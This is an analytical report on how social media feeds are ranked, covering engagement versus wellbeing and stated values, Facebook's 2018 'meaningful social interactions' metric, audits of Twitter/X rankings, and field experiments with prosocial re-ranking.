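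The language model GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each of 19 values, from 0 for absent or contradicted to 6 for strong. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's score is the weighted sum. In the researchers' example, Jeanne wants more posts about caring and fewer about achievement, so she weights them 1 and −1. Jeff wants the reverse. A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for everything else gets 6 in her feed and −6 in his. If it also scored 4 for achievement, it would get 2 in hers and −2 in his. If Jeanne then decided that she likes hearing about her colleagues' successes and raised her weight on achievement to 0.5, the post's score in her feed would rise to 8.

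The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with people's on 4,562 posts. The model's scores differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while an individual person's scores differed by 1.07. The model was therefore about as reliable as one human judge, but people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans compared two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed in 73% of trials if they had changed one slider and in 62% if they had changed more than one. Results were similar when the researchers replaced X's order with a random shuffle, so people were not just noticing that the familiar order was missing.

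For 47 people who could change all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06, where 1 means the same order). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues infer that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a shuffled feed would also have a correlation near zero, and X's ranking had already selected the posts in both versions. Better evidence is that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's order, and that values with a personal focus were more prominent than social ones.

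These experiments show that people can recognise the values they asked for, at least in a single session, but not that anyone felt better or treated others better. A feed full of posts about caring might make a reader kinder or only irritate her. Value-based ranking is therefore closer to stated preference than to an outcome goal, although a company could choose the weights with an outcome in mind.

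### Wellbeing as a launch metric or a limit

A company can also leave wellbeing out of the formula and use it to decide which changes to keep. It could survey the two groups in an A/B test and choose the version with higher life satisfaction. Or it could keep pursuing engagement, with a guardrail that limits how far a change may lower life satisfaction. The measure doesn't have to be as good for a guardrail, because the company only needs to detect harm, not find the best possible feed.

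How strict a limit is depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose life-satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a company blocks only changes that cause a statistically significant fall, and surveys 500 people in each group, a change that lowers satisfaction by 0.1 will pass nearly nine times in ten. If the company must rule out a fall of more than 0.05, it needs about 20,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of approving a harmless change. Under the first rule, a company can weaken the limit by surveying fewer people. Even the second rule can miss a gradual decline, because 25 changes that each lower satisfaction by 0.04 would together lower it by one point. A long-running holdout group would help reveal such a decline.

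Limits can also apply to single recommendations. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes that a travel app suggest an outing only if the probability that its benefit exceeds its cost is above a threshold. Suppose a restaurant across town has an expected benefit of 10 and a travel cost of 8, while a nearby café has an expected benefit of 6 and a travel cost of 1. If the uncertainty about each benefit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the restaurant has a 69% chance of being worth the trip and the café has an 89% chance. With a threshold of 80%, the app suggests the café. If no outing passes the threshold, it suggests nothing. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rule on simulated travellers. The rule would work less well for a social feed, where one post takes a few seconds to view and any harm builds up over thousands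 of posts.

Without such a limit, an intervention meant to protect wellbeing can increase the engagement it was supposed to reduce. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. In a randomised experiment, the clips raised late-night use by 14.75%, and engagement remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, which responded to the interest in celebrities that the clips revealed by showing more celebrity videos. A limit on late-night use would have flagged the campaign in its first week.

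### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook overhauled its News Feed ranking to try to improve users' wellbeing. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher, and would show fewer videos and other posts from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg said research had found passive viewing to be worse for wellbeing than interacting with people, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

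The company's aim may have been sincere, but it also had a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually leave. An employee in a training video cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the business risk of an app that was bad for them.

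Staff had little over a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. The resulting metric, MSI, thus combined what people found meaningful with what kept them posting. It gave these points in the first half of 2018:

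| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If a holiday photo gets 20 likes and one heart from friends, whose reactions count in full, it earns 25 points. A news article on which five strangers each write "You people make me sick" earns 5 × 30 × 0.3, or 45 points. The reduction for strangers was too small to offset the extra points for comments, and the formula gave an insult as many points as a congratulation of the same length.

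The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. The internal documents conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report a decline, while Metz cites a 2019 note describing an increase in time spent looking at News Feed. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feed had fallen.

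Facebook's researchers then found signs that the metric was rewarding hostility. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that his most divisive material was spreading while posts about self-care and animals struggled. In November 2018 the researchers found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019 researchers reported that one Polish party had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the party blamed the new ranking. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tactics, but the complaints came from several countries and fit the incentives in the formula.

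Outside data partly support this. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* describes a report by the tracking company NewsWhip that found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent a year after the change. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected 193 million posts from pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They found that the change sharply raised the political share of content, mainly by making non-political posts less visible. But they studied what people could have seen from those pages and groups, not what appeared in their feeds.

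Staff proposed remedies, including removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook made that change for civic and health content in spring 2020. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then Facebook was using MSI, which was supposed to represent wellbeing, to decide what to launch, and a drop in it could block changes meant to reduce harm.

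The angry reaction followed a similar course. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook cut the reaction's weight from five likes to four in 2018. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the weight to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero that September, after staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change, so the high weight had apparently not been helping engagement.

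In 2021 Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) studied 40 American news organisations and found that Facebook's algorithm changes over those years substantially reduced the visibility of news, most of all from low-quality outlets. When visibility recovered, reactions rose for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for high-quality ones.

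A Facebook spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The spokesperson added that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for wellbeing than the alternative. Both statements may be true, but the internal complaint was that the change made the feed angrier, not that it caused all political division. And even if talking to friends is good for people, Facebook rewarded comments, many of which came from strangers arguing. The company would have been more likely to notice the difference between the two if keeping the change had depended on wellbeing itself, or even on users' ratings of their feeds.

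### Paternalism, political bias and weak measures

Defenders of engagement would call outcome goals paternalistic. One reply is to optimize for the preferences people wish they had. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* found that this benefited users but somewhat lowered engagement. Another reply is that a company has to choose some default, because only 1% or 2% of users adjust a control, according to recommender operators who attended Partnership on AI's workshop. These replies work for effects on the user herself, but bridging needs a different defence, since a committed partisan may not want it even on reflection. Its defenders can say that preventing harm to others is not paternalism, but they then have to show that the harm is real.

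Facebook faced charges of political bias as soon as it used the language of health. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, called "healthy" a "cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. Traffic to Breitbart, a right-wing site, fell by 46% in the first half of 2018, compared with 13% for BuzzFeed and 12% for ABC News. Those figures do not establish bias, because Facebook was also demoting publishers in general and some sites may have depended on it more than others. But a classifier for "toxic" posts could easily penalize one side's way of speaking more than the other's, so a company should publish the classifier's error rates for each side.

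Bridging is less open to this charge because it requires approval from both sides, but it is still not neutral. Ovadya and Thorburn note that left and right can share a prejudice against a minority, and that conflict sometimes drives social change. A civil-rights campaign that most people in both parties disliked would score badly. Some Facebook staff similarly thought anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* suggests letting people affected by a ranking help define its metrics, for example by judging which of two posts should rank higher. That would make the choice of metrics more legitimate, but a majority could still outvote a minority.

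The objection about weak measurement is the hardest to answer, because Facebook's experience supports it. Defenders of wellbeing goals can fairly reply that engagement is also a weak measure of value, and that a company can survey wellbeing directly in a random sample even if it cannot score posts for it. Their case is stronger for using wellbeing as a limit than as a target, because a measure too imprecise to rank posts can still reveal serious harm. A company that claims to have such a limit could publish its survey details, the largest fall in wellbeing it will accept, and the changes it has rejected, so that others can judge the limit.

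## Does engagement part from what people value?

Defenders and critics of engagement accept that behaviour is sometimes a poor guide to what people value, but they disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters. If the gap between behaviour and values is small, plentiful data and quick tests are good reasons to keep engagement as the goal, but if it is large, a platform can get steadily better at holding people's attention while serving them worse. Two mathematical models show how a gap could arise, and two studies of Twitter, now X, tried to measure it.

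### A user in conflict with herself

The example of the party host who keeps refilling the crisps comes from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, in which Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan turn the idea into a model of a person scrolling through a feed one item at a time. Her reflective side compares each item with whatever else she could be doing. Her impulsive side only reacts, and if an item appeals to it, she goes on to the next one before her reflective side can stop her. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as her real ones.

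While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average and costs her *W*, the value of what she could have been doing instead. After each item, her interest continues with probability *q*. The feed's "moreishness", *p*, is the probability that an item pulls her on to the next one whether or not she is still interested. A visit therefore begins with a stretch that she wants, averaging 1/(1 − *q*) items, and may end with a stretch that she doesn't want, averaging *p*/(1 − *p*) items:

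items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

She knows her own weakness, so she opens the app only if she expects a net benefit. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
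| Too moreish | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

The very moreish feed and the more interesting one both lengthen her visit from 10 items to 14, but her benefit falls to 1 with the moreish feed and rises to 7 with the interesting one. A platform that records only visit length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, her visits grow to 15 items, at which point she gets no benefit. If the feed becomes any more moreish than that, she quits, even though her visits had been getting longer until then.

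This is a problem for retention as well as for time spent. The person in the example keeps coming back while her benefit falls from 5 almost to zero, so her return visits don't show the decline. In a real population, people with better things to do would leave sooner, so the number of users would be more informative than the length of their visits, but it would still show the decline late.

Moreishness is not always bad. A funnier video may be harder to stop watching and also more enjoyable on reflection, so engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. They can also diverge when no one is acting on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap, and each video she watches takes up time worth 1 to her. Five good videos worth 3 each give her a net benefit of 10. Ten padded videos worth 1.5 each hold her interest for twice as long but give her a net benefit of 5.

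Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a nearly perfect guide to what people value if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The second condition is hard to meet for a platform that carries both tap-repair advice and celebrity gossip. A company could check how far it is from meeting the first by asking people how much they had meant to view. If they wanted 10 items and viewed 14, the four unwanted items imply a moreishness of 0.8. But the company shouldn't aim only to minimise unwanted use, because that would also fall to zero if people never opened the app.

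The platform in this model aims only to improve its users' welfare, but it still fails them because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer. So a company may sincerely believe that its goal is benign and be mistaken. The model cannot show how common this is. It also assumes that the self who wanted to stop at ten items has more authority than the self who went on to fourteen, which an anti-paternalist would dispute.

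### Rare tastes that engagement misses

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that engagement can be misleading even when people always choose what is best for them. In its model, a platform shows a person two items at each visit, and she picks the better one or does something else. Popular items have the same average value for everyone, set here at 1. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, averaging zero across all people. If 1% of people are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them.

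A person who sees two popular items picks one of them about 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, the figure falls to about 76% for most people and rises to nearly 100% for fans of the niche item. The fans' engagement can rise by at most 16 percentage points, but the value they get rises from about 2 to about 99. If fans are 1% of people, their gain in engagement on a single visit doesn't make up for the loss of about 9 points among the other 99%. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show the niche item, even if it takes future visits into account.

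Their remedy is to show more varied items at first. The platform offers one popular and one niche item, watches what the person picks, and drops the niche items if she keeps ignoring them. It needs no survey, because fans reveal themselves by their choices. The cost depends on how much the platform cares about later visits:

| Value of the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in average value to users |
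|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The gain of 53% for a loss of 0.12% depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The figures apply in the limit where fans of the niche item become vanishingly rare, and the model makes the item more valuable to each fan as the number of fans shrinks. Almost all of the gain goes to those few people, while everyone else is slightly worse off during the trial period. Besbes and colleagues also simulated platforms that know nothing about tastes in advance and use a simpler rule. These platforms show each person a mixture for a fixed period, then show whichever type that person chose more often. Value still rose substantially in many settings, particularly where few people liked the niche items.

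The model has only one kind of niche item, and nobody's tastes change or wear out. It also counts engagement as a yes or a no, whereas watch time or return visits would register some of a fan's enthusiasm. Zielnicki and colleagues' estimates for Netflix suggest that real platforms already have a reason to recommend more than the hits. The result probably applies best to tastes that a platform has not yet discovered, such as a teenager's love of medieval music, where trying something unfamiliar lowers engagement in the short term.

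### Twitter users rate their tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes a February 2023 audit in which Smitha Milli and five colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about the tweets that the platform's ranking chose for them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the emotions of the tweet's author, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side.

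The comparison with followed accounts matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will have an angry feed however Twitter ranks it, so the audit measured what the ranking added. The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

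| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

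People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. They therefore probably somewhat preferred the ranked non-political tweets to the chronological ones. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier and a little happier, so the ranking seems to have promoted emotional tweets in general, with anger dominating in politics. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company that wants people to return would avoid upsetting them. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that the data did not support.

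In Twitter's own experiments, users with a chronological feed saw far fewer posts a day, which suggested a much stronger preference for ranking. The two results are in different units, and a small improvement in each tweet could add up over a long session. Still, anyone who judged how much people valued the ranking by how much more they used it would probably have overestimated its appeal. Twitter could also have truthfully announced that users preferred its choices to a chronological feed, but the average would have hidden the political result.

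The audit captured only one moment, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion of the other side changed for long. The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). The chronological feed didn't purely reflect people's own choices, because the ranked feed influences whom they follow. Readers may also have misjudged the tone of political tweets, but this seems not to have mattered much. The pattern was similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets' tone and politics.

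### A feed made of what people say they want

The researchers also used the ratings to build an alternative feed. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger and less partisan content, and it made readers happier. This result is encouraging for platforms that train their rankings on surveys.

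However, the reduction in hostility was one-sided. People removed tweets by their political opponents and tweets that attacked their own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers also did not view their opponents significantly more favorably than they did with Twitter's own ranking. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore be calmer and also reinforce what they already believe.

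The small selection may partly explain this. Half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking, and a reader who rejected her opponents' insults might have welcomed a civil argument from them if there had been one to rate. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile one. This made attacks on the other side much less common without tilting the feed further towards the reader's own side. So some of the divisiveness had remained only because people gave several tweets the same rating, not because they had asked for it.

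### Values on X's For You feed

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values instead of their ratings of single posts. The sample was 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024, chosen to match the country in ethnicity, gender and party. Participants said how important each of Schwartz's 19 basic values was to them, the same list that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to build their value-ranked feeds. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's Following feed, which shows accounts they follow, and For You feed, which X ranks. A language model scored the values expressed in each post.

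The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. X amplified posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, showing them more often than the Following feed would suggest. It played down posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. Finally, they correlated these results with each person's own ranking of the values. A negative correlation means that X tended to amplify the values that the person ranked lower.

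| What the researchers compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all users, the correlation between their values and X's ranking was −0.15, so the ranking leaned slightly against what users valued. For any two of the 19 values, X's amplification matched the user's own order about 45% of the time, compared with about 60% for posts from followed accounts and 50% by chance. X's amplification matched the user's order about 42% of the time for Democrats and close to half the time, as chance would, for Republicans.

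Three of the researchers wrote in an article carried by Stuff that the amplified content is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. This ratio is a poor measure of the difference because the Republican figure is so close to zero that small changes in it would greatly change the ratio, and in the repeat study the figure was positive. It is safer to conclude that X's ranking was moderately out of line with Democrats' values and roughly neutral towards Republicans'.

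Users did not notice most of this. When the researchers asked users which values they thought X amplified, the answers had a small positive correlation with the users' own values, 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. So a company that asked users whether their feed reflected their values would have received mildly reassuring answers.

### Replies as a cause

Likes and reposts matched people's values, so a ranking trained only on them should not favor posts that conflict with those values. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies pull the ranking in that direction. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it, and the code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with posts that offend her, the system learns to show her more of them, which leads her to reply again.

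The direct evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, about 65 of them (6.8%) replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their main figures also appear to use a single estimate of how strongly X amplifies each value, averaged over all users. If so, the gap between the parties may arise because X promotes tradition and rules to everyone and Republicans care more about them. X would still be misaligned with Democrats' values, but this would not show that it had learned what provokes each person.

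Likes and reposts made up more than 90% of the engagement recorded in the study, and they went mostly to posts that fit people's values. *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Stanford's summary of the study, therefore overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

Better support for the role of replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said in a post on X that the ranking had once favoured replies but no longer did. He called the reply predictor the "largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait, and said the company had known that angry replies brought them more of it. A month earlier, X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order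 of magnitude. The company did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

Bier's account makes the researchers' explanation much more plausible, because X could observe the effect of replies on millions of people. It also means the 2024 figures may no longer describe the feed. But Bier did not define ragebait or publish the measurements, so outsiders have only his word for the improvement.

The findings about replies also complicate Milli, Belli and Hardt's 2021 estimate that people valued 93% of the recommended tweets they replied to. The estimate is based on use of the "See less often" button, which a person who enjoys a fight or feels obliged to correct a falsehood may never press. Whether that person values the tweet depends on how value is defined, and can't be determined by counting replies.

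*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), an earlier audit, found that for 51 far-left participants, Twitter raised the visibility of far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. Left and centre-left participants also saw more from like-minded accounts. These results seem to conflict with the study's. The platform may have changed between the two, but both results could also be true at once, because a post from a reader's own side can be an angry demand for punishment, which does not reflect her values if she cares most about kindness.

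### What stated values leave out

People's accounts of what they want are also flawed, and they depend on how the question is asked. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. In Milli's audit, people who rated individual tweets slightly preferred the ranked ones. The poll asked a different population about social media in general, but it is also easier to dislike "the algorithm" in the abstract than the posts it picks. The heaviest users in the poll preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. They may get the most from ranking, or they may find it hardest to stop scrolling.

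*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a 2023 review, suggests asking people in advance and in general terms what content they want, rather than having them rate it as they scroll, because those ratings may repeat the same biases as clicks. It cites preliminary research in which most American users said they wanted more accurate, nuanced, friendly and educational content. But people may give such answers because they sound good. Someone who asks for nuance but reads only headlines may be failing to live up to his values, or he may have given the answer he thought a thoughtful person would give.

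Another limitation of the 19-value scale is that it measures what matters to people in life, which may differ from what they want to read about. A nurse who spends her days caring for others may open X for jokes and football, and a feed with few posts about caring would suit her well. The correlation of −0.15 is therefore evidence that X's ranking promoted different values from the ones its users hold, but only weak evidence that it left them worse off. Milli's audit asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown, which is closer to a judgment of the feed itself. Neither study asked people a week later whether they were glad to have seen the posts.

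A feed built on values could also create what Epstein, speaking to 404 Media, called "value echo chambers", in which people see only what agrees with their values. He said this would be a "very scary and dark reality". He speculated that many people would want variety if they stopped to think about it, but said he had no data on that. The twenty-tweet experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, at least for politics.

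### Where the gap is wide

The evidence for a gap between engagement and what people value is strongest for political posts, where Twitter's ranking favoured tweets that were angrier and that users wanted less. Replies are the least reliable of the common signals of what people value, since people reply both to friends and to strangers who infuriate them. For most posts, the gap looks small. Users mildly preferred the posts that the ranking chose, and the posts they liked and reposted broadly matched their values. Both studies cover the same platform, so they provide little evidence about a music service or a shop.

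This is a stronger argument against counting every reaction as approval than against learning from behaviour. A company could keep using likes and reposts but give replies less weight in political arguments. It would also need to report satisfaction separately for political and other posts, because the ranking Milli and her colleagues audited would pass if judged only by its average of +0.06.

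## What happens when the goal is changed?

If ranking by engagement shows people angrier political posts than they want, a different goal might make them less hostile to one another, but it might also drive them off the platform. Platforms can test both possibilities on millions of users but publish few of the results, so outside researchers have looked for ways to run the tests themselves.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison so far, a six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. The team invited researchers to propose "prosocial" rankings, designed to improve relations between people, and had a panel of experts judge the entries. They tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own, which used software from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw paid part of the cost of those two.

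### Re-ranking a feed from outside

The researchers ran the experiment without the platforms' involvement. Volunteers installed an extension, a small program that runs inside the Chrome browser. When a volunteer opened one of the three sites, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared on screen and sent the text of the first 50 or so to the researchers' server. The server reordered the posts and, in some versions, removed some or added others. It returned the list after half a second, and the browser displayed it like any other feed. Advertisements and posts without text kept their places. The control group's posts also went through the server and came back unchanged after the same half-second, so slower loading can't explain a difference between the groups.

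Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had already used this technique on X. The technique lets outsiders test a goal that the company has not chosen. But an extension can use only posts that the platform sends or that the researchers collect, and the platform's own ranking keeps running and learning from the volunteer's clicks.

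The two rankings built on Jigsaw's software changed only the order of posts. Its classifiers score each post for six constructive qualities, including curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and one ranking sorted posts by the average. The other also subtracted points for manipulative language, such as fearmongering, and for abuse:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × manipulation − ½ × abuse

Suppose a post about a strike tells a moving personal story but insults the employer, and scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 on the three terms. A plainer post scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The simpler ranking puts the moving post first, 0.6 to 0.4. With the subtractions, the plainer post ranks first, 0.35 to 0.15.

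The competition's rankings changed which posts people saw. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts such as one by a conservative praising a Democrat. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Add News filled up to 15% of the feed with posts from 95 reliable news outlets.

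### Small gains and some losses

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of polarization to the 49th. On the feeling thermometers, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth and leave a gap of about 39 degrees.

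The evidence for this fall is not strong. The thermometer result alone is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The full index, which adds questions about having friends in each party, is significant, but it would not pass a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the team tested.

The evidence that people's experiences got worse is stronger and would pass the same test. The researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they thought was bad for the world. An index of these answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations.

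In the table, an asterisk marks results that meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Constructive posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
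| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

The ranking that moved hostile posts down had the best results, with less polarization and no clear harm to people's experience, but the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experiences may have worsened because nobody tested the rankings on users beforehand, or because more news about the other party is dispiriting.

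Wellbeing did not change measurably, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. Empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change measurably either, even for people whose feeds had extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

In their headline results, Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X, changes of about −6.5%, −11% and +11% relative to average use. They present these as results for all five rankings, but the figures match the results for the two Jigsaw rankings almost exactly. This is probably because the calculation compares people whose feeds changed on the same date, and most of the control group shares a start date with those two rankings. Weighting each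 ranking's result by its number of users gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.11 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

### Dropout and desktop use

The team approached more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. The study included the 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025.

People dropped out at similar rates across the groups, so comparing them is probably fair. But the dropouts made the estimates less precise, and the results describe people who will tolerate a research extension for months. The polarization estimate also reflects less than six months of changed feeds. The first rankings started in September and the others in October, so people had used them for three to four months by the last survey. The estimate also uses a survey from the week before the election, when some Facebook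 feeds had been changed for little more than a week.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants actively used the three sites for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day. More than half said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. People estimate such times badly, and the 90 minutes include other apps, but most of what participants saw was probably on phones, where the extension did not work.

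Stray and colleagues argue that extending the change to people's phones as well would reduce polarization more. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning it might also make people's experience even worse and further reduce the time they spend on Facebook.

### Switching the platform's ranking off and on

The best-known earlier tests were a set of large experiments that Meta ran with academics during the 2020 US election. One gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to findings quoted in the magazine Reason, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and polarization did not fall. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither change reduced polarization, and removing reshares left people knowing less about politics.

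*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for these results, which many readers took to mean that ranking has little effect on politics. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the ranking on for some people and off for others.

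Switching the algorithmic feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions, including views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no clear effect on opinions, which matches the results of Meta's experiments. Affective polarization and life satisfaction did not change in either case.

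Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some began following them. By the end of the study, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who turns the ranking off after years of use still follows the accounts it led her to, so the parts of her feed that affect her opinions may not change much.

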